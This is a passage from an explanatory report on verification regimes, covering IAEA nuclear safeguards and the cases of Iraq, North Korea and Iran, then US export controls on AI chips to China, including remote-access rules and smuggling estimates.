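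A careful diverter would take a little material from many cans instead of emptying a few. Taking 200 g from each of 40 cans leaves more falsified cans for inspectors to find, and a sample of 56 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one. But to detect the shortfall, inspectors need an instrument that can tell 1.8 kg from 2 kg. Taking 8 g from every can would put a falsified can in any sample, but only a very accurate measurement could reveal that 0.4 percent was missing.

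For this reason the IAEA splits its sample among several methods. Inspectors check many cans with quick radiation measurements that show whether most of the plutonium is missing. They examine fewer with more accurate instruments and send material from a few to a laboratory. The sampling formula assumes that inspectors notice every falsified can in their sample, so the real chance of detection is somewhat lower than the target.

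### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Measuring the same cans every month would waste most of the inspectors' time, so after checking a store they can seal the door and install cameras. On the next visit, they mainly have to check the seals and the recordings. A simple seal closes a loop of wire and carries unique markings. An electronic seal may monitor a loop of fiber-optic cable, log every opening and protect its data with cryptography. Inspectors also have to examine the loop and the container, because someone could remove material through a hole in the container without breaking the seal.

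Staff sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took material. Inspectors measure the material again to find out. Where remeasuring would be very difficult, they normally use two separate systems from the start, such as a seal and a camera.

Two plants could also cheat together by lending each other material for the count. One remedy is to inspect both at the same time. Another, which the IAEA uses at fuel factories, is an electronic mailbox. The operator enters data about its operations almost as they happen, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random days to compare the entries with the material. The operator can't adjust the figures to suit the visit because it has already submitted them.

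Governments limited these powers when they negotiated INFCIRC/153. On a routine inspection, inspectors may see the records but may enter only the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the government have agreed on. They must normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at most others, though they may make some visits unannounced. The government can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. Routine inspections of a reactor may take no more than 50 person-days a year.

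### Why accounting fails at a large reprocessing plant

These methods work best on material that sits in cans. At a reprocessing plant, workers dissolve used fuel in acid, and the plutonium flows through tanks and pipes behind thick concrete. Nobody can count it item by item, and even the amount entering the plant is uncertain until the solution reaches the first measuring tank.

A large plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, which is roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate. The IAEA's standard for such plants is a standard deviation of 1 percent, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

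Suppose the IAEA investigates only apparent losses above about 186 kg, a threshold that a plant with no diversion would cross in only 1 percent of years. If somebody takes 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm rises from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. They would have to take 186 kg, or 23 significant quantities, for that chance to reach 50 percent. A lower threshold would catch smaller thefts but cause more false alarms. The 1 percent measurement standard dates from the 1970s, and better measurement helps, but even at 0.5 percent the standard deviation would be five significant quantities.

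A diverter at such a plant can take an amount of plutonium small enough to fall within the measurement error, without falsifying any records. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The diverter can also overstate how much plutonium went into waste, which makes the unexplained amount smaller, so inspectors have to check the waste too.

Large discrepancies can arise without any diversion. In 2003 Japan announced that its pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, about 3 percent of the total. Most of the gap was attributed in later calculations to waste and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Nobody has produced evidence of diversion, but inspectors could not have ruled it out from the accounts alone.

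Calculating the balance more often makes a quick theft easier to detect. The plant would handle about 667 kg a month, so a 1 percent measurement error would be 6.7 kg. If someone took 8 kg in a month, the chance of an alarm would be about 13 percent. Operators can't empty the pipes every month, so they estimate what is in each vessel, a method called near-real-time accountancy. But a diverter could instead take 0.7 kg a month for a year. Adding up the monthly balances may not reveal this, because a badly calibrated tank produces the same error every month, and those errors accumulate instead of canceling out.

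At these plants inspectors rely heavily on other evidence. They check the pipework during construction, before radiation makes much of it inaccessible. Unattended instruments record movements of solution, so inspectors can look for transfers that don't match the operator's declarations. Cameras and radiation detectors cover the openings through which plutonium could leave. Inspectors also take their own samples, and at the largest plants they may be present continuously. INFCIRC/153 allows up to 30 × √E person-days of routine inspection a year at a plutonium plant, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. For 8,000 kg, the limit is almost 2,700 person-days, or about nine inspectors working full time.

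A diverter could easily hide the loss of 8 kg in the annual balance, but would find it much harder to get the material out of the building without causing an odd change in a tank or setting off a detector. It is difficult to say how much harder. Inspectors can calculate the chance that a random sample will include a falsified can, but they have no comparable formula for the chance of catching a diverter who has spent years studying the cameras. Their confidence in a large reprocessing plant therefore depends partly on judgment, which may be another reason suppliers have been reluctant to sell such plants.

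### The system in 2025

The latest annual Safeguards Statement covers 2025. According to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the statement, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year and carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 plants and other locations. That is about two verifications per location. In 2024 the IAEA carried out slightly more, over 3,000, at somewhat fewer locations.

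In 2025, IAEA inspectors collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals, and the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In the early 2020s, member states paid for safeguards mainly through the IAEA's regular budget, at roughly €150 million a year. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, described the agency's resources as limited.

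The IAEA had comprehensive agreements in force with 182 states. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. Those 75 had accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. For another 95, it concluded only that declared material had stayed in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear activity, because their agreements were an outdated version that restricts inspection.

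Even the narrower conclusion depends on access. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without new declarations, reports on the damaged plants, and access to check them, it could not conclude that all of Iran's declared material was still in peaceful use. Even with full access to everything a government has declared, inspectors who check 438 of the 1,000 cans in a store learn nothing about cans in a building the government never declared.

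## What did nuclear inspectors miss, and what was added afterwards?

Iraq put most of its nuclear weapons program into buildings it had never declared. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and through the 1980s IAEA inspectors went to its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the reactor fuel Iraq had listed and found all of it. They had no routine right to enter other buildings on the site, where Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb.

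### Iraq, 1991

The declared fuel contained roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Iraq was secretly trying to make more, mainly with calutrons, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 curves a little more sharply and lands in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people were looking for them elsewhere. Iraq also had a centrifuge program that used German designs and expertise, and a site for developing the weapon itself.

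All this came to light only after Iraq was defeated in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to give up the program and let inspectors go anywhere. In June, with the help of American intelligence, a team caught up with trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors still took photographs. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found papers on weapon design, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days.

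Iraq admitted to another plan in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had decided to extract the uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb within months. Inspectors found the fuel in place that November, and the bombing that began in January ended the plan. Because visits were about six months apart, inspectors could easily have learned of a diversion too late. Safeguards on declared material were therefore somewhat weaker than in the usual account of Iraq, which holds that they worked for declared material and failed for everything else.

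In early 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" at a place the government had not declared. Safeguards agreements already allowed this, but the agency had never used the power to look for a hidden plant. The board also moved up the deadline for declaring new plants. Governments had previously needed to send the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Under the new rule, called modified Code 3.1, they must send it as soon as they decide to build. The suppliers adopted their full-scope rule a few weeks later.

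### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that in a single run in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor.

Inspectors in North Korea wiped equipment in the reprocessing plant with cloths and took samples of plutonium and waste. The plutonium could be dated because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount present shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several reprocessing runs between 1989 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium it had supposedly come from, which meant that North Korea had more plutonium or more waste somewhere.

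The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. Estimates ranged from grams to enough for one or two bombs. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste storage sites, one under freshly laid earth and trees. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea called them military sites, refused, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty.

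The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of a secret enrichment program. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

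In North Korea, inspectors caught a false declaration within months. But no government could threaten a penalty or offer a reward that mattered more to North Korea than its plutonium. Over the next three decades, the IAEA never again demanded a special inspection from an unwilling government.

### The Additional Protocol

After the cases of Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA began taking environmental samples at declared plants, which its existing agreements allowed. It needed each government's consent for wider powers, so it drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997 (INFCIRC/540), a model agreement that a government can add to its safeguards agreement.

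Under the protocol, a government declares more than its nuclear material. It describes every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its plans for the next ten years, and its research on the fuel cycle, even research that uses no uranium. It also declares the factories that make certain equipment, such as rotor tubes for centrifuges. A government that wants a secret plant must also leave the plant's supply chain out of its declaration, which gives inspectors more chances to notice a gap.

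Inspectors can also visit more places. On a nuclear site, they can ask to see any building, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. At a location the government has not declared, they can ask to take environmental samples. If the government can't let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, such as letting them take samples nearby. The government may cover equipment to protect commercial or military secrets, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

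To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth. A laboratory then searches the cloth for microscopic particles and measures the isotopes in each. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle at 60 percent must have come from an enrichment plant. Such particles are very hard to clean away, but they can also travel on secondhand machinery, so a particle found at one site may come from enrichment done elsewhere.

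The protocol also gives inspectors trade data. Every three months, governments tell the IAEA which listed equipment they have exported, how much, and to whom. The IAEA can ask the importing government to confirm each delivery. If one country reports shipping centrifuge parts to another that has declared no enrichment, inspectors know which country to question. But the list closely follows the suppliers' trigger list and leaves out dual-use goods like the inverters that Pakistan bought. The IAEA learns about those only when governments or companies volunteer the information.

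Governments can decline the protocol. It was in force in 144 states by June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Brazil and Argentina, which can both enrich uranium, had long refused it, saying it put an extra burden on countries that had already given up nuclear weapons.

### How a clean record leads to lighter inspection

With these extra sources, the IAEA evaluates whole countries as well as individual plants. A team compares the government's declarations with inspectors' findings and whatever else it can gather, including export reports, satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments. It also works out the plausible routes to a bomb. For example, a country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant would have to remove used fuel and extract the plutonium in secret. The team estimates how long each step would take and concentrates on the most revealing signs, such as missing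 fuel assemblies or purchases of shielded windows and acid-resistant tanks.

If several years of this work turn up no unexplained inconsistency, the IAEA may draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all of the country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. This means the IAEA has found no sign of diversion, of misuse of declared plants, or of undeclared material and activities, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). The evaluation can take a long time. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for 2024. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 63 other states with the protocol were still waiting.

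The IAEA can then reduce its routine inspections under what it calls integrated safeguards. For example, inspectors normally check used fuel every three months, in case the country has a secret reprocessing plant. If the IAEA is confident that no such plant exists, a theft of used fuel is much less urgent, and a yearly check may be enough. The agency also replaces some scheduled visits with fewer visits at random times. Early estimates of the saving were about 5 percent of all inspection days, and about 20 percent at reactors and factories for low-enriched fuel. In 2024, 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion were under integrated safeguards, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

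A country can earn this treatment even after admitting a breach. When South Korea's protocol took effect in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium with lasers, some of it to 77 percent, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The IAEA investigated, found no sign that the work had continued, and drew the broader conclusion for 2007.

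The IAEA also reconsiders the conclusion every year, and a country can lose it without being accused of wrongdoing. The European Union noted that the agency was again unable to draw it for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of its material. The IAEA had no indication that Ukraine had done anything wrong.

This is the closest nuclear precedent for trust that builds up over time. But ten years in which inspectors find nothing wrong count for less than ten independent tests, because if satellites and informers missed a plant last year, they will probably miss it this year too. Russia objected in the early 2010s that judging each country as a whole would encourage the IAEA to rely on intelligence from that country's rivals and to treat similar countries differently. The agency promised to use objective technical factors, but someone must still decide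 how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

### Iran's undeclared sites

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Iran had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1974 but had declared neither plant. It had not agreed to replace the old 180-day rule, so it could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz.

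Iran had no such defense for its earlier experiments, in which it tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. For months it kept inspectors from taking samples there while it renovated the building. When inspectors took samples in August 2003, they found particles of highly enriched uranium. Much of this had arrived on parts from Pakistan, through A.Q. Khan's network. That supported Iran's claim that it had not made the material itself, but also confirmed that it had secretly bought parts that no exporter had reported.

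Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which then imposed sanctions. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had disclosed to the IAEA only days before. Exiles and intelligence agencies had found both big plants, and inspectors had then established much of what Iran had done with them.

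### Sanctions in exchange for verification

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent for 15 years, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched material, and to store most of its centrifuges under seal. The Security Council tied sanctions relief to inspection. Under its resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), six earlier sanctions resolutions and a related one would end once the council received an IAEA report that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. That happened in January 2016.

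The council also asked the IAEA to report as soon as it could draw the broader conclusion for Iran. Some further restrictions and sanctions were to end when the IAEA reported this or after eight years, whichever came first, so a clean record would have brought Iran earlier relief.

Monitoring went well beyond ordinary safeguards. At Natanz, an instrument on the pipes measured the enrichment of the gas continuously, where inspectors had once waited weeks for laboratory results. Inspectors could also visit the plant daily. Cameras and seals covered the workshops that made centrifuge rotors. This monitoring was planned to last 20 years, and inspectors were to track uranium from the mills for 25. To run a secret plant, Iran would therefore have needed secret sources of both uranium and centrifuges.

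Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If it refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site, a majority of the deal's members could require it to do so after a dispute of at most 24 days. Critics said a government could empty a small workshop in that time. Supporters pointed to Kalaye Electric, where months of renovation had not removed the uranium. The critics' objection is stronger for work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, which may leave no uranium behind.

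Iran could buy nuclear-related goods only through a procurement channel. Suppose a German company wanted to sell an Iranian factory a vacuum pump on the suppliers' dual-use list:

1. The German government sent the Security Council a proposal that named the item, the buyer and the intended use.
2. The council passed it to a working group of the deal's members, which normally had 20 working days to object.
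3. If no member objected, the group recommended approval, and the sale could go ahead unless the council stopped it within five more working days.
4. Germany had to secure the right to check how the factory used the pump, and to notify the IAEA within ten days of delivery.

The channel's main advantage was that any listed purchase outside it was a violation in itself. A customs officer who found a listed pump on its way to Iran outside the channel did not have to prove that it was meant for centrifuges. The channel handled only a few dozen proposals in its first three years, and the members approved most of them. The low number could mean Iran was buying elsewhere, but many banks and exporters were also avoiding Iran altogether.

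### From withdrawal to war

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles. The IAEA had reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits, except that it had twice held slightly too much heavy water. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in announced steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the deal's extra monitoring, and in April it began enriching to 60 percent.

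Inspectors kept their ordinary access to declared uranium, so they could still measure what Iran was making. They could no longer follow the centrifuges. The IAEA has not entered Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot estimate how many machines the country has. Nor could it stop what it was measuring. After the board censured Iran in November 2024, Iran announced a fourfold increase in its monthly output of 60 percent uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

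Meanwhile, the IAEA was still investigating Iran's past nuclear activities. It concluded in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that three undeclared locations had belonged to a structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had not credibly explained them. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

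The agency and Iran agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections might resume, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. Later that month, the UN sanctions came back into force after Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback", which the Security Council had designed so that no permanent member could veto it. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November.

The United States and Israel started a new war against Iran on February 28, 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran's enriched uranium would be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The UK government (2026) said the board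 had been obliged to report Iran since June 2025 but had delayed to give it time. Russia and China can veto any new penalty.

### What the IAEA can still verify in Iran

In the IAEA's latest report, dated November 13, 2026, Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any of it.

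Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, and the IAEA had verified all but 8 kg of it. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity within a month, but inspectors have been unable to check the stock for 17 months. They also do not know where another 8,600 kg of less enriched material is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

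Inspectors are still working only at the Bushehr power plant. Elsewhere, the IAEA depends largely on satellite images. Grossi told the Security Council in October that these showed no repairs at the bombed plants, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). In March the agency estimated that a little over 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz. But satellites cannot see into tunnels. The IAEA does not know exactly where at Isfahan an enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 is located. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day Israel attacked.

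### Did inspection fail in Iran?

Critics of the Iran nuclear deal can point to many things that inspectors missed or never resolved. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) notes that the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear work in Iran for more than two decades, with a pause from 2015 to 2018 while the deal was in effect. On this reading, governments settled for good access to declared plants instead of finding out the truth about secret ones. Iran also kept the skills and many of the machines it needed to enrich uranium to 60 percent once it chose to.

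Defenders answer that inspection worked until the United States broke the deal. While it held, Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium stayed small and inspectors knew where it was. Even in 2025, the IAEA had clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, Iranian ambassador Reza Najafi says that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect.

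The defenders have the better case for 2016 to 2018, and largely for declared uranium up to the strikes. The critics are right about the sites that Iran hid before 2003, which ordinary safeguards did not find. Neither view excuses Iran's current refusal of inspections, because its duty to accept them comes from the NPT and did not lapse when the United States left the JCPOA, as argued in *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

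Iran's complaint about security is harder to dismiss. Its officials argue that inspectors' information could help an enemy choose targets, and The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. This does not prove that the findings caused the attacks or that the attackers used inspectors' data to choose targets, since foreign intelligence agencies had known about Natanz and Fordow for years. But a government that expects an attack whether or not it cooperates has little reason to reveal where it moved its uranium.

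## What do chip export controls deny today, and how well does it work?

Iran had promised by treaty to let inspectors count its uranium, but no treaty gives anyone a right to count AI chips. The United States has therefore mostly tried to control who can buy them. It has rewritten its rules repeatedly since October 2022, often because buyers or sellers had found a way around them.

### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

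The first rule applied to China as a whole. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that military-civil fusion makes controls on the army alone ineffective.

The rule covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. For China, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept the calculating speed but lowered the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, so they needed no license. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults BIS for relying too much on connection speed and for underestimating what a developer could do with many weaker chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

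In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. This caught small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. To stop Chinese buyers from ordering through third countries, BIS also extended the license requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 percent of an H100's TPP but faster memory. Memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate text with a trained model. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue.

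All these rules worked by denial. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in January 2025, added some verification. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with broad exemptions for 18 close allies and quotas for most other countries. Companies planning large data centers could have applied for a standing authorization instead. Those from the United States and certain allied countries could have received a single authorization to build around the world, and others could have received one for specified locations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. In return, they would have had to meet security standards, report on their chips and let American officials review their sites. No other chip rule has come as close to the nuclear suppliers' bargain, in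 which buyers must admit inspectors to get the goods.

Industry and several partner governments objected to the rule, and in May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce it. For the next 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule were still valid, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Selling the H200 to China

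In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security followed with a rule that allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not.

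Much of the rule is still a presumption of denial, which covers faster chips, re-exports to China from other countries, and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Officials will therefore consider a Chinese company's application to buy H200s for Shanghai, but they presume they will refuse the same chips to its subsidiary in Singapore. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the license requirement applies to such companies wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026).

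The rule also caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, BIS could license up to 500,000 for China, which would add substantially to Chinese computing power.

The verification happens mostly before delivery. The independent laboratory may test only a sample of each shipment. Applicants must name any remote users who are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. A buyer that sells AI services must promise not to transfer model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) without disclosing the transfer, according to Mondaq (2026). The rule doesn't require anyone to visit the buyer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that selling H200s to China gives Chinese developers more computing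 power and also makes enforcement harder.

The laboratory test also lets the US government collect a 25 percent tariff on chips made in Taiwan, because the test must take place in the United States and the chips have to pass through American customs to get there.

So far the policy has produced few lasting sales. Nvidia recently said it had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on December 4, 2026. In the quarter that ended in October, it still made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to the region.

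### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips can rent time on them. BIS had long advised that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, since no goods, software or technology reached the customer. As direct sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies built many of the new data centers partly to serve Chinese customers, though not all of the demand was Chinese.

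The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, targets this business. Its limit of 12 million TPP applies to exporters as well as data centers. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than that. The same limit covers companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit.

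758 H100s are a small part of a commercial data center, but they can still train a serious model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 chip time. An H100 calculates as fast as an H800, so 758 of them would need about five months for the same training. This estimate leaves out the earlier experiments, which also use a lot of computing power.

BIS counts access at each data center separately, unless several are "linked" and operate as a single pool. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected data centers without passing the limit at any of them. It would have trouble combining the chips for a single training run, but it could use them to answer customers' questions or run separate experiments. The rule also doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported.

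Most of the new verification consists of questions about a data center's customers. The exporter must find out how the data center screens them and whether any are under Chinese ownership or control, even indirectly. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Nuclear suppliers used a similar presumption when they treated a buyer's second enrichment plant as a copy of the first. The exporter must also consider whom the data center's customers serve. If a Singaporean customer trains models for a company in Beijing, BIS counts this as access for the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

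These questions give BIS far more information about who is renting chips than it had before. But the answers come from companies that want the sale, and the rule has no provision for measuring how much computing power each customer uses. The rule also exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. A chip that ranks videos during the day can train a language model at night, and a report alone won't reveal the training.

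For Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, the rule requires a license for the chips themselves, whatever the use. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. The exemption covers only this country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a license if it rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies.

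In July 2026 the United Arab Emirates became eligible for many license-free American exports, and the Commerce Department approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a license (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). The November rule requires a license for any other buyer there. Washington is therefore relying on the identity of a few trusted companies and on an agreement with their government.

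The rule also tightens controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips designed by companies the US government hasn't approved. Huawei reportedly obtained AI chips from TSMC through an intermediary, and looser rules would make it easier for others to do the same.

Finally, the rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the standing authorization for data centers, which had let companies get chips faster if they accepted American site reviews. Companies lost this option just as many of them came under new license requirements.

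BIS may also have to defend its authority in court. It treats a data center that starts renting to Chinese companies as making a new "transfer" of its chips, even if the chips never move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests BIS once thought it needed new legislation. The bill passed the House but never became law. BIS also now reads a 2023 rule as having always covered chips bought for a data center whose main remote user is Chinese, and says companies that violated the rule should report themselves. This reading is likely to be unpopular because some companies did business believing it was legal.

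### The bills in the defense act

Congress is close to putting three controls into law through the annual defense act. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include them, Eastland reported. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both houses still had to pass the bill.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also let Congress block licenses for advanced chips, much as Congress can block arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The executive branch can now tighten or loosen the rules alone, as it did three times with the H20. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*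 (2026), BIS extended its blacklist in 2025 to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change for a year because of trade talks with China.

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply US controls to those countries' companies. An earlier version would have banned the companies from servicing certain machines already in China, while the current version would require them to get American permission.

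Both acts are mainly about denial. The Chip Security Act would add verification by requiring a way to track exported chips' location or keep an inventory of them.

The White House added the remote-access provisions to the AI Overwatch Act, but the administration had still not endorsed the three bills as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Beijing opposes all three.

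### How many chips get through

Nobody knows how many controlled chips have reached China illegally. Nuclear inspectors can compare what a plant received with what remains there, but no agency keeps that kind of inventory for chips after export.

The best-known estimate, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because Grunewald and Fist worked from public evidence of smuggling operations and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling never became public. The median therefore deserves less confidence than its frequent quotation suggests.

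If the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is right, smuggling could have given China nearly as much raw computing power as its legal purchases of Nvidia's H20. In 2024 analysts expected Nvidia to sell over a million H20s in China that year, and a million of them have a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. The smuggled chips would have a combined TPP of about 2.2 billion if they were all H100s.

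The Financial Times instead used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. It concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's controlled chips had reached China in three months. At the price it reported, about $500,000 for a server with eight B200s, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 of those chips. The estimate covers only transactions its reporters could trace.

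Criminal cases give firmer numbers for individual schemes. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. They said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Such cases prove that smuggling happens on a large scale, but they cover only the people who got caught.

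### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case charged three men, including a co-founder of the company, but not the company itself. Prosecutors allege that the men sold servers through a Southeast Asian company, which bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked many of them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors also allege that about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

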